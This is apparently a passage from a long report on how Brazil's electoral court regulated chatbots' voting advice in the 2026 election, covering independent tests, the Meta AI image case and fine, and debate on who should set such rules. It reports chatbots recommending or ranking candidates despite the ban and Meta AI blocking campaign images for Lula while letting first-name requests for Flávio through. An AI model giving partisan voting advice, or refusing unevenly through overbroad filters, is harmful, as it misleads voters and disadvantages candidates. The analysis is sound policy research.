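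The reversal does not cover chatbots' recommendations, because article 9-I applies to violations of articles 9-B to 9-E and the chatbot ban is in article 28. A party that complains about a chatbot must therefore prove its case, and the fast procedure for election complaints does not allow complex technical evidence. Bellizze wrote in an opinion in the Meta case that complainants must submit their proof with the complaint. For a chatbot, they would have to record many answers before going to court.

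### Compliance plans and the court's reply to its critics

Article 125-B requires internet companies to write a compliance plan listing the measures they are taking to meet each duty, with deadlines, expected results and measurable indicators. This part of the resolution was the most likely to give the court information about how chatbots behave.

In March, Boselli and colleagues called the plans an important advance but found two gaps in the resolution. It did not clearly require companies to publish the plans, so it was possible that nobody outside the court would ever check them. It also tied the plans to the registration that companies need before selling political advertising, so a company that sells none, such as OpenAI, might have been exempt.

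The court largely closed both gaps on 27 July with its order on safeguards, signed by Nunes Marques, the court's new president. The duty now covers companies that sell no political advertising, and the order names generative AI services. The threshold is 5 million monthly users in Brazil, though the court can demand a simplified plan from a smaller service with a significant effect on the election. Companies must publish part of each plan, including a description of every measure and an overall figure for its results. They may keep technical details confidential and can still choose their own technical methods.

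For chatbots, the plan must explain how the company keeps them from giving opinions and recommendations and how it detects attempts to get around the safeguards. The company must also test the safeguards before and during the election period, a duty that Macia (2026) lists among the order's main points in *TSE impõe regras a Big Techs para plano de conformidade eleitoral*. But the detailed test results stay in the confidential part of the plan, and the company need not include them in its final report, so voters may not learn how often the chatbot fails.

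The order allows the court to commission a technical audit and does not accept a company's word as sufficient proof. But in exceptional cases a company may withhold information even from the court, on grounds such as trade secrecy or a foreign law, if the court's president accepts the reason. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported that this version was looser than an earlier draft and concentrated decisions with Nunes Marques.

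A company that files no plan gets five working days to file one. After that, the TSE publicly lists it as a defaulter, may demand the missing information directly and bars it from registering to sell political advertising until it has an approved plan. The bar could hurt a social network, but it doesn't affect a chatbot company that already refuses political adverts. The deadline for the plans was 16 August, seven weeks before the first round. Companies had at least ten working days to answer any request for more information, so the court had time for only a few exchanges with each company before the vote.

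## What chatbots and the electoral court did in Brazil's 2026 election

Brazilians voted for a president, a new Congress and state governors on 4 October 2026. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking a fourth term, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president, went on to a runoff on 25 October. By then the electoral court's ban on voting advice from chatbots was more than seven months old. Several groups had tested how chatbots answered voters, and the court was in a dispute with Meta that was partly about the company's chatbot.

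### Seven chatbots before and after the ban

ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked seven chatbots much the same questions in March, before the court published its rule, and again in May, about two months after the rule took effect. The institute's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) covers the March round.

The researchers used a new free account with each service and a new conversation for every question, so that earlier exchanges could not influence the answers. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, and which candidate was best overall, on crime, on health and on the economy. They also asked for the best candidate for governor in five states, the one with the most voters in each region of Brazil. A few other questions were about trust in the voting system.

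On average, the chatbots ranked or prioritised candidates in 66 percent of answers in March and 78 percent in May. ITS Rio gives these shares for each product:

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six chatbots fell from 77 to 74 percent. Claude ranked candidates much more often in May, while DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, did so about half as often as before. Most scores are based on 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer moves a score by nine points. The changes for ChatGPT and for Perplexity, an AI search service, therefore mean very little.

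In March, Meta AI declined to answer nearly every political question, which gave it a perfect score but made it almost useless to voters. When the researchers asked who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information about candidates "for this year", apparently without recognising that the year was 2026.

In early April, Meta replaced the Llama model behind the chatbot with one called Muse, and ITS Rio thinks this may explain the reversal. By May, every answer contained a list, table or hierarchy of likely candidates. Many had a section on what people were saying on social networks, with references to Instagram and Facebook profiles. For the governor's race in Bahia, Meta AI summarised the slogans each side's supporters were posting.

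Either Meta's safeguard did not carry over to the new model or the company decided to drop it. In either case, a regulator who had tested Meta AI in March and been satisfied would have been wrong about it a few weeks later.

### Lists, odds and an open recommendation

The May results do not prove that seven companies broke the rule. The ban may not yet have applied, and ITS Rio used the strictest possible reading, counting any ordering of candidates as ranking, whatever the criterion. It did so because no court had yet interpreted the rule and the researchers found its four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest, prioritise) unclear.

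This reading covers, for example, an answer Claude gave in May. When the researchers asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to name one, saying the choice depends on each voter's values. It then summarised the race according to recent polls, as many newspapers would, starting with Lula in the lead and Flávio Bolsonaro as the main challenger, and suggested comparing the candidates' programmes.

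Grok went much further when the researchers asked who would be best at fighting crime. In what it labelled a "practical recommendation", it told the user to regard Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor of Goiás, as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. It suggested Flávio Bolsonaro for people who wanted a tougher national approach. This breaks the rule under any interpretation, but ITS Rio counted it the same as Claude's summary.

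Perplexity's answers fell between these two. It called Tarcísio de Freitas the "strongest name" for governor of São Paulo, citing the 82.5 percent chance of victory that bettors on a prediction market gave him. The question had been who was the best candidate, which is different from who was likely to win. On the presidency, it reported that the betting site Polymarket had Flávio Bolsonaro ahead, at about 44 percent to Lula's 38, while several polls had Lula ahead in the first round. The order of the candidates therefore depended on which source the chatbot put first. Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned the sale of such bets in April.

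DeepSeek often did what the court wanted. When asked about São Paulo, it apologised, said it could not recommend candidates, and referred the user to the electoral courts' websites and the candidates' programmes.

Candidates with little support in the polls seldom appeared in any chatbot's answers. ITS Rio cites Samara Martins, Hertz Dias and Rui Costa Pimenta, all from small left-wing parties. The Dutch data protection authority had found the same weakness in voting advice, but in Brazil chatbots left these candidates out even when they recommended nobody. A court enforcing the ban on indirectly disfavouring candidates would have to decide whether leaving someone out of a list breaks it.

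The chatbots improved most at mentioning official sources, such as an electoral court or a party, which the rule did not cover. On average, 30 percent of answers mentioned one in May, compared with 12 percent in March. Gemini's share rose from 8 to 58 percent, mostly because it ended answers with advice to consult the court's website, though without a link. The companies may have made this change because of the attention the rule attracted, or it may have happened because the election was getting closer and the models were searching the web more.

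ITS Rio found factual errors in 4 percent of answers in both rounds, far fewer than Demos found in Scotland. Demos asked about individual constituencies, whereas ITS Rio mainly asked about the country's best-known politicians. The errors in March were worse. Perplexity said Brazil would not hold a presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed a health campaign group, Frente pela Vida, as a presidential contender. In May the errors were mostly out-of-date party memberships. ITS Rio also seems to have counted leniently. It recorded no errors for ChatGPT, although in March ChatGPT named Jair Bolsonaro among the figures usually discussed for the presidency without adding that the electoral court had barred him until 2030.

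### Later tests and why they disagree

In April, between ITS Rio's two rounds, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be. All three gave names, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the technically best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, who had already ruled out running for president, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Lula ranked between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists, with praise for his experience and criticism of his age. Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear.

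ChatGPT had given ITS Rio more cautious answers. In both rounds it replied that no candidate was objectively best and offered to help compare programmes. AFP asked nearly the same question but requested several names instead of one, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to treat the question as a request for a list of strong contenders.

The campaign group Eko tested chatbots in August, and InternetLab, a research centre in São Paulo, tested them in September. In October, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution, found that chatbots rarely recommended a candidate. But when an answer named both candidates, it named Lula first 98.7 percent of the time.

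That last figure has possible explanations other than favouritism. Lula was the sitting president, and he led the first-round polls that the chatbots had been quoting since the spring. A model that lists candidates by poll standing, or by how often the news mentions them, would nearly always put him first. The companies were evidently not using alphabetical order, which would put Flávio Bolsonaro ahead of Lula by first name or surname. Nobody knows whether coming first in a chatbot's answer wins a candidate any votes. Developers could easily remove doubt about favouritism by having their chatbots list names alphabetically or in random order.

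FGV's and ITS Rio's results may be less contradictory than they seem. Suppose a chatbot refuses to recommend anyone and then reports that Lula has 39 percent in a poll and Flávio Bolsonaro 35. ITS Rio would count this as ranking. A study that looks for recommendations would find none, and a study of name order would add one more answer with Lula first. All three findings would be correct, so a regulator that publishes a compliance rate without defining what it counted could make the same chatbot appear to follow the rules or break them.

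Timing also matters because in March and May the parties had not formally chosen their candidates, so the chatbots had to select which politicians to include. By October there was an official list, and after the first round only two candidates remained. The companies also had to submit their compliance plans in August. If chatbots recommended candidates less often in October than in March and May, those plans may have helped. But new models, closer media attention and different questions could have produced the same change, and no test compared Brazil with a country that had no such rule.

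The tests also show no consistent political lean. The chatbots AFP tested ranked two right-wing governors above Lula and put Flávio Bolsonaro last, while the October answers put Lula first. The most serious complaint of the campaign was about a chatbot that was much more helpful to Flávio Bolsonaro's supporters.

### Prosecutors, meetings and a request to Google

The court had no specific fine for developers whose chatbots recommend a candidate, so it relied largely on persuasion, including meetings with the companies.

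The fast procedure for complaints about campaigning is open to parties, coalitions, candidates and prosecutors, but not to ordinary voters. A voter who asked a chatbot whom to vote for and received a name could report the answer, but somebody else would have to take the case to court. Parties had little reason to complain about answers that favoured them.

Prosecutors are better placed to act on a test that shows faults affecting several candidates. Federal prosecutors added ITS Rio's May report to a case file opened in 2025, before the court wrote its rule. In September the electoral prosecutor, whose office represents the public interest in election cases, was pursuing an inquiry.

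In October, Google received a request over false quotations attributed to Lula. Unlike a recommendation, an invented quotation falls under the ban on voting advice only if a court considers it a way of disfavouring a candidate. It is also easier to judge, because Lula either said the words or didn't, while people can disagree about whether a list ordered by polls is a ranking.

### Meta AI and the candidates' names

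The case against Meta began when Brasil Pronto pra Mais, the coalition supporting Lula's re-election, accused the company of limiting the reach of his social media posts. On 10 October the court gave Meta 48 hours to show that it was treating Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 48h para Meta provar tratamento igual a Lula e Flávio* (2026). Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, lists other allegations by the coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, including election adverts paid for from abroad and attack adverts made with AI.

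Three days later, people on WhatsApp and Instagram began reporting that Meta AI would not make campaign images for Lula but would make them for his opponent. *Meta AI gerou imagem com o nome de Flávio* (2026), by Projeto Comprova, a group of Brazilian newsrooms that check claims together, describes tests the group's reporters ran that evening and the next morning. They asked the chatbot in WhatsApp for campaign images of both men. It produced them for "Flávio" but refused the same request for "Lula". In some refusals, it cited Brazil's election rules.

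Meta gave its explanation to the news site g1. To comply with the rules, it had temporarily stopped Meta AI from recommending candidates or generating images of them. It had now taken further steps so that requests containing only a candidate's first name and ballot number would be blocked too. (Brazilians vote by typing a number into a machine, so campaign images usually show it. Lula's was 13 and Flávio Bolsonaro's was 22.)

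This suggests that the unequal treatment came from a filter Meta introduced to obey the court. Lula is known by a single name, which would be on any list of terms to block. Flávio is a common first name in Brazil, and a filter that looked for "Flávio Bolsonaro" would miss requests that left out the surname. Comprova's reporters noted that the requests that got through had left it out. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have not seen the filter.

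Meta chose to ban all images of candidates, which the court's rule did not require. A broad ban is simpler to describe and seems safer, but one that works for only one side creates the favouritism the court had prohibited. The two campaigns would have been on equal terms if Meta had made images for everyone or for no one.

A tester could have found the fault in minutes by sending two requests that differed only in the candidate's name and number. The court's July order already required companies to test their safeguards, so Meta either did not try this pair of requests or did not act on the result.

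Users noticed the problem quickly because they wanted pictures to share. Two supporters could compare results and see that one had received a banner and the other an error message.

Reports differ on how soon Meta fixed the fault. Correio do Povo's *Inteligência artificial da Meta se recusa a criar artes de campanha* found that first names and alternative spellings still got around the restrictions on the afternoon of 14 October. Jornal de Brasília's *IA da Meta diz ter tomado medidas, mas continua criando imagens* (2026) reported that the disparity had continued after Meta announced its new measures. But in Comprova's tests that same afternoon, Meta AI refused to make images of either candidate, and refused again when reporters repeated the request for Flávio Bolsonaro in new conversations. Differences in wording, or a correction that reached some users before others, could explain the conflicting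 results.

Lula's side took the matter to the court the same day, as Panho (2026) reported in *IA da Meta favorece campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro*.

### Seventeen orders before the runoff

The court acted on 15 October, ten days before the runoff. Bellizze, the judge in charge, gave Meta 24 hours to correct the faults in Meta AI and set a fine of 500,000 reais for each day it failed to comply, according to *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. The full court later upheld his interim decision, whose 17 orders were to remain in force until the end of the runoff.

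The TSE ordered Meta to have its chatbot apply an identical criterion to both candidates, but did not specify how often Meta AI should refuse or which images it should make. Meta could choose the technical solution, and the TSE could check the result without taking a position on campaign images in general. Most of the other orders concerned Facebook and Instagram. In the ruling, the TSE stressed that it had told Meta to adjust and correct its tools and had not interfered with what anyone said.

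The ruling also records how well Meta complied with the orders. These are some of the main ones:

| Order to Meta | The court's finding in November |
|---|---|
| Apply the same criterion to both candidates in Meta AI | Partial compliance |
| Stop limiting the reach of either side's political posts, except where the rules allow it | Partial compliance, supported only by general assurances |
| Have a person review restrictions on the candidates' advertising accounts | Partial compliance |
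| Lift restrictions wrongly placed on the Lula campaign's advertising account | Compliance |
| Deliver the paid promotion that the Lula campaign had not received | Compliance |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Compliance |
| Suspend election adverts bought by people with no right to buy them | Late compliance |
| Finish investigating 255 profiles alleged to be inauthentic | Late compliance |
| Report within 48 hours on the steps taken | No compliance |

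During the case, Meta told the court that its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7 percent of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1 percent of image requests relating to Lula (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*).

These figures describe the period before Meta corrected the filter. They fit the explanation about names, because some of Bolsonaro's supporters presumably typed his surname and were refused just as Lula's supporters were. The ruling's summary gives the rates but not the number of requests, so it doesn't show how many images Lula's supporters were refused. They could also have made a banner with another program. The case proves unequal treatment, but there is no evidence that it changed any votes.

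Anyone outside Meta would have found it very hard to measure these rates, because only Meta had records of what its users had asked for. Journalists could show that the chatbot treated a few matched requests differently. Public criticism alone led Meta to change the filter on 14 October, a day before the court's order. The court contributed by obtaining the figures and setting a penalty for failing to finish the correction.

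### Meta's defence

Jordão (2026), in *TSE manda a Meta comprovar que dá igualdade de tratamento*, reported on 19 October that Bellizze had again ordered Meta to prove equal treatment. The judge was not satisfied with Meta's first response because, according to Macia (2026) in *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão*, some documents were in a foreign language, the logs used Pacific time, and Meta had not distinguished posts removed on a court's orders from those removed under its own policies. He gave the company another 24 hours and doubled the daily fine to 1 million reais.

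Meta replied that it had neither resisted nor disobeyed the court's orders. It said it was complying fully but had the right to ask for changes where it saw technical or legal limits. It submitted a table matching each document to one of the court's points, and said in a technical note that its systems handled both campaigns' content the same way.

The court had allowed Meta to exclude the candidates' official accounts from its recommendations, as an older rule requires, but not the accounts of their supporters. Meta answered that it was excluding only posts that a supporter and a candidate had published jointly, not supporters' accounts. A joint post is a single item in Meta's system, so Meta could not recommend it from the supporter's profile without also recommending it from the candidate's. The court accepted this, noting that the same limit applied to both sides.

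Meta also described new procedures that would last until the runoff. If its systems automatically restricted either candidate's advertising account, a person would review the restriction within two hours. A new list of approved advertisers, drawn from the court's data, would limit political adverts to registered candidates, parties and party alliances.

On confidentiality, Meta pointed out that the judge himself had restricted access to campaign data when he admitted Flávio Bolsonaro to the case as an interested third party. The company claimed to be doing the same for users and advertisers not involved in the dispute. This concern is partly reasonable, because records of who asked a chatbot for campaign images would reveal people's political views, but it is a weaker reason for withholding total numbers or a description of a filter.

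According to *TSE ouve Meta e campanhas de Flávio e Lula* (Kusumoto, 2026), the court heard Meta and both campaigns on 20 October at a meeting Meta had requested. The runoff took place five days later, before the court had decided whether Meta had complied.

### The fine in November

The judges held that the case continued after the election because they still had to decide whether Meta had carried out the orders and what should follow if it had not. On 10 November they unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, as Bellizze had proposed, for missing deadlines and providing incomplete information (Maia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*). Meta had replaced some of the court's deadlines with its own and submitted reports in English. About a fifth of the entries in its report on suspended adverts were incomplete.

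Bellizze acknowledged that Meta had taken steps to make the chatbot's refusals more even between the two candidates, but found no proof that it treated requests for them identically afterwards. This left Meta to prove equal treatment. Reporters had seen Meta AI refuse requests for both candidates on the afternoon of 14 October, but a handful of tests could not show how it responded to other users, and Meta had provided only part of the technical information the court wanted about the tool's filters.

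The court refused the coalition's requests to raise the fine to 10 million reais and to find Meta in contempt. Bellizze wrote that a finding of deliberate favouritism would need strong proof of intent, which this fast procedure was not designed to produce. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Meta helped Flávio Bolsonaro on purpose. A badly designed filter is enough to explain the difference in refusals. The court also rejected Bolsonaro's challenge to how Bellizze had managed the case, ruling that a third party has to accept a case as it stands when he joins.

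The fine goes to the public fund that supports political parties, not to Lula's Workers' Party, as Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) explains. The sum is tiny for a company as large as Meta. It penalized Meta only for disobeying the order of 15 October, so Meta paid nothing for the earlier days when its chatbot refused nearly every request for an image of Lula.

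The court checked Meta's compliance from the documents in the file, without commissioning an expert or testing the chatbot. It let Lula's campaign see the documents Meta had submitted, except for technical information protected as a trade secret. The campaign could read some files only at the court's registry and could not copy them. Outside researchers therefore cannot check how the filter worked or whether Meta's correction was complete.

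## Who has the right to set the rules

Brazil's electoral court had the power to order changes to Meta's chatbot. Whether an election authority ought to have that power is a question of legitimacy, or whether voters and rival parties have good reason to accept its rules even when the rules go against them. The case for election authorities runs as follows:

1. Rules on what chatbots tell voters during a campaign affect who wins power.
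2. Rules with that effect should come from a body that has a public mandate, treats all parties equally, gives reasons and allows appeals.
3. Election authorities meet those conditions.
4. AI companies do not.

If all of this is true, election authorities should write the rules. But these arguments apply more strongly to some rules and authorities than to others.

### How much power the rules allocate

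Rules on airtime allocate political power, since time the law gives one party is unavailable to its rivals. Chatbots probably matter less so far. On rough assumptions, their voting advice might change the margin between two leading parties by half a percentage point.

Rules also differ in whether they favour particular parties. The chatbots in the Dutch tests mostly recommended one of two parties, so allowing voting advice helps those two and forbidding it helps their competitors. A requirement to give the correct polling date favours no particular party. Rules on voting advice therefore most need a public mandate, but election authorities have their clearest mandate over facts such as polling dates.

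Whoever decides how a chatbot responds is making a choice with political effects, so leaving chatbots alone would not avoid the problem. For example, if a company has its chatbot refuse to recommend anyone, some voters who would have learned of a small party that suits them will fall back on a party they already know.

### Bodies that guard elections

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, explains in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) why many constitutions do not leave elections to the ordinary branches of government. Legislators and ministers belong to parties that want to win, so they have a conflict of interest when they write or apply election rules. Election commissions and anti-corruption agencies are meant to be free of this conflict.

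Tarunabh Khaitan, a legal theorist, calls bodies such as election authorities "guarantor institutions" in a 2021 article of that name. Some constitutional norms are not self-enforcing, because the people with the power to uphold them often gain by breaking them. A constitution can therefore assign a specialised body to guarantee a particular norm and give it the expertise and independence to do so.

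Both accounts are mainly about politicians and officials, but their reasoning also applies to an AI company that can influence an election and may gain from the result. But Khaitan's account also suggests that unelected commissioners are easier to accept when their task is specific, such as counting votes or checking spending. Deciding how much attention a chatbot should give a small party's housing policy is much more open-ended.

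Some existing election authorities also fail to meet the conditions in the argument. Brazil's TSE gave detailed reasons for fining Meta but explained its ban on voting advice in one sentence. India's Election Commission has been hesitant about complaints against the prime minister. Where a government department runs elections, the minister in charge may be a candidate.

A German case shows how a public mandate can make those who set the rules answerable in court. The Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that compares users' political views with those of parties. In May 2019 Volt, a small party, complained to an administrative court in Cologne that users could compare their answers with only eight parties at a time, which put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage. The court agreed in a reasoned ruling less than a week before the European election, and the agency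 took the tool offline until it reached a settlement with Volt. Volt could not have brought the same complaint about ChatGPT, because the duty to treat parties equally binds the state and not private companies.

### What companies offer instead of a mandate

An AI company can argue that its users consent to its rules, since they choose the chatbot, accept the terms and can leave. That may be enough for disputes between the company and its users. But a candidate whom the chatbot leaves out of its answers has not agreed to those rules, and would still be left out after cancelling a subscription.

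Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) describes how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderated posts through private systems that had come to resemble legal ones, with detailed rules and trained staff to apply them. Users had little say in those rules and few ways to hold the companies to account, a weakness that AI developers' election policies share.

Companies can provide appeals and public participation without the state. In 2020 Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders, began reviewing the company's decisions about posts, with the power to overturn them and a duty to publish its reasons. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But the company decides whether to set up such a process and what it may cover, and a vote by 1,000 Americans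 does not give anyone a mandate to set rules for an election in Brazil.

OpenAI accepts that election authorities should have some role. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) reports working with "trusted election authorities" to provide accurate voting information and to help keep its systems from "unduly recommending or ranking candidates". OpenAI still chooses which authorities to trust and what counts as "unduly". That discretion is valuable where a government controls the election commission, but the case for letting a foreign company make the final decision is weaker in a country with a respected, independent commission.

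### Political spending by AI companies and their executives

Some of the people who control chatbots were also among the biggest political donors in the American midterms of November 2026. Elon Musk, who controls the company behind Grok, gave $486 million, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). This was more than anyone else gave, and nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024. He supported Republicans and put more than $200 million into the Texas Senate race alone, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*. He also runs Tesla and SpaceX, so AI policy was only one possible motive.

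Other donors were more clearly trying to influence AI policy, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that about $75 million of that came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

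A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to the network, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donation on elections. As of June, Meta had $65 million in two dormant committees, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

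The two networks spent the most on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary. Throughout the campaign, voters could ask ChatGPT or Claude about Bores while OpenAI's president was helping to defeat him and Anthropic's chief executive was helping to elect him.

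None of this shows that either chatbot treated Bores unfairly. But a judge with a comparable stake in a case would be expected to hand it to a colleague, and OpenAI cannot hand ChatGPT to another company during a primary.

OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the spending, writing in a blog post that no outside political group speaks for the company (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman described the gift as personal and dropped plans for another $25 million, telling staff that the super PAC had become a distraction. Some OpenAI employees announced they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group. A company whose staff disagree this openly would probably find it hard to bias its chatbot in secret.

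Newspaper owners have political interests too, and most democracies let them endorse candidates, so a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify a company from setting its own policy. But newspaper readers can see that an editorial is opinion and can usually find out who owns the paper, whereas a chatbot's recommendation looks like impartial analysis prepared for the person who asked. The spending figures are a good reason to require disclosure and outside checks, but a weaker reason to have a public body write all the rules.

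### A newspaper, a broadcast or a private conversation

Election authorities usually have a mandate to run the vote, but that mandate does not clearly cover what citizens read before they vote. Some authorities interpret their own powers narrowly. In September 2024, for example, the US Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on campaign deepfakes and instead confirmed that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

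An election authority's mandate over chatbots depends partly on whether they are more like broadcasters or newspapers. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to make broadcasters give airtime to people they had attacked, because frequencies are scarce and stations need a licence to use them. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. A chatbot uses no scarce frequency, so by this reasoning it is closer to a newspaper.

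But rivals can read a newspaper and answer it, while nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a voter. No democracy would send election officials to monitor a similarly private conversation between friends, but a chatbot, unlike a friend, advises millions of people at once.

Financial advice may be a better comparison than any of these. It is private and personal, yet many countries regulate it without banning recommendations. They require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest and recommend only suitable products. Similar disclosure rules for chatbots would require AI companies to state their interests and explain how their models match voters to candidates. A suitability rule would not work for voting advice, because a regulator can show that an investment is too risky for a pensioner but cannot prove that someone voted for the wrong party.

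### The voter who asked for advice

A ban on voting advice stops voters from getting something they have asked for, unlike a limit on campaign spending, which restrains people who are trying to reach them. Mia Taylor, for example, told Claude what kind of groups she trusted and wanted a recommendation in line with them. A public body needs a good reason to stop an adult from getting such a recommendation.

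Supporters of a ban can point out that chatbots' voting advice is often poor, as the Dutch and Danish tests found. But governments do not normally ban bad political advice, and people are free to vote as a horoscope suggests. This defence would also weaken as chatbots improved, and it would fail if one matched voters to parties as reliably as an established voting advice application does.

A better defence is that a chatbot's answers affect people other than the voter using it. When a widely used chatbot overlooks a party, it does so for everyone who asks, which harms the party's candidates and supporters even if every user is satisfied. That justifies some public interest in the answers, but not necessarily a ban, because requiring AI companies to use a method that outsiders can check would also protect those candidates.

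Bans may also suppress more than they are meant to. Jack Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes how governments increasingly control speech by pressuring the companies that carry it. A company that faces penalties for allowing prohibited speech, and gains little from allowing permitted speech, will tend to block too much. Meta's blanket block on images of Brazil's candidates fits this pattern.

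### Why not leave it to the legislature?

Many people who want public rules would rather have a parliament write them. A parliament has a broader mandate than an election commission, debates its laws in public and can weigh fair elections against freedom of expression. Germany's Constitutional Court requires parliament itself to settle the essential questions when a rule affects fundamental rights. Brazil's ban on voting advice is open to this objection because the country's Congress had passed no law on what chatbots may tell voters.

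The best reply is Tushnet's point that legislators are also candidates, so how quickly they restrict a technology may depend on whether it helps or embarrasses them. Timing is also a problem. Under article 16 of Brazil's constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to any election held within a year of its taking effect. This stops a majority from rewriting the rules just before a vote, but a law passed in early 2026 might have come too late for the October election, whereas the TSE was able to act in March.

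Brazil's Supreme Court has let the electoral court (TSE) fill such gaps. In October 2022 it upheld a TSE resolution that sped up the removal of false claims about the electoral process, despite the chief federal prosecutor's argument that the TSE had taken over the role of Congress.

In South Korea, parliament wrote the deepfake ban and the rule against scoring candidates' pledges, and the National Election Commission enforces them. The Commission therefore does not have to infer a power over speech from a general duty to hold fair elections, and voters can blame legislators for a bad rule. This arrangement answers the objection to an election authority writing its own mandate, but it does not strengthen AI companies' claim to set the rules themselves.

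### American rulings on election deepfakes

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts both legislatures and election authorities. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. Courts have struck down several of the existing state laws.

California passed two such laws in 2024. One, AB 2839, let people sue over "materially deceptive" AI-made election content, although satirists could protect themselves by adding a label. Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", challenged it along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee. On 29 August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to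 protect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also objected that the law censored speech and forced people to add words the state had chosen. HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers, adds that he faulted the state for resorting to censorship before trying fact-checking and answering false claims with true ones.

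The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them. Musk's company X joined the challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Mendez blocked this law too, this time on the ground that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025).

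A ruling from Hawaii in January 2026 is more relevant to election authorities because the law at issue let the state's Campaign Spending Commission fine people for reckless use of election deepfakes. In U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park agreed that the state's interest was compelling. But experts for both sides thought teaching voters to recognise fakes would help, and the state's expert mainly objected that it would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The law's defenders also had not shown that existing laws, including one against knowingly publishing a false voting date, were inadequate.

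Park added that candidates do not sue over a fake that helps them, so a law that looks neutral will in practice punish only speech that hurts a candidate. That concern is weaker for a duty to treat candidates equally, because any breach harms someone who then has reason to complain. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as an important victory for satire over an overly broad law.

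An American state that copied Brazil's ban on voting advice would probably lose in court if judges treated AI models' answers as protected speech. The ban would restrict speech because of its subject, and courts apply their strictest test to such laws. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a state may not make it a crime for a newspaper editor to urge readers on election day to vote a particular way.

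A narrower rule on voting dates and locations would have a better chance in court, but even requiring a link to the election office could be challenged as compelled speech. But courts do not reject every disclosure requirement. A judge refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

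### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

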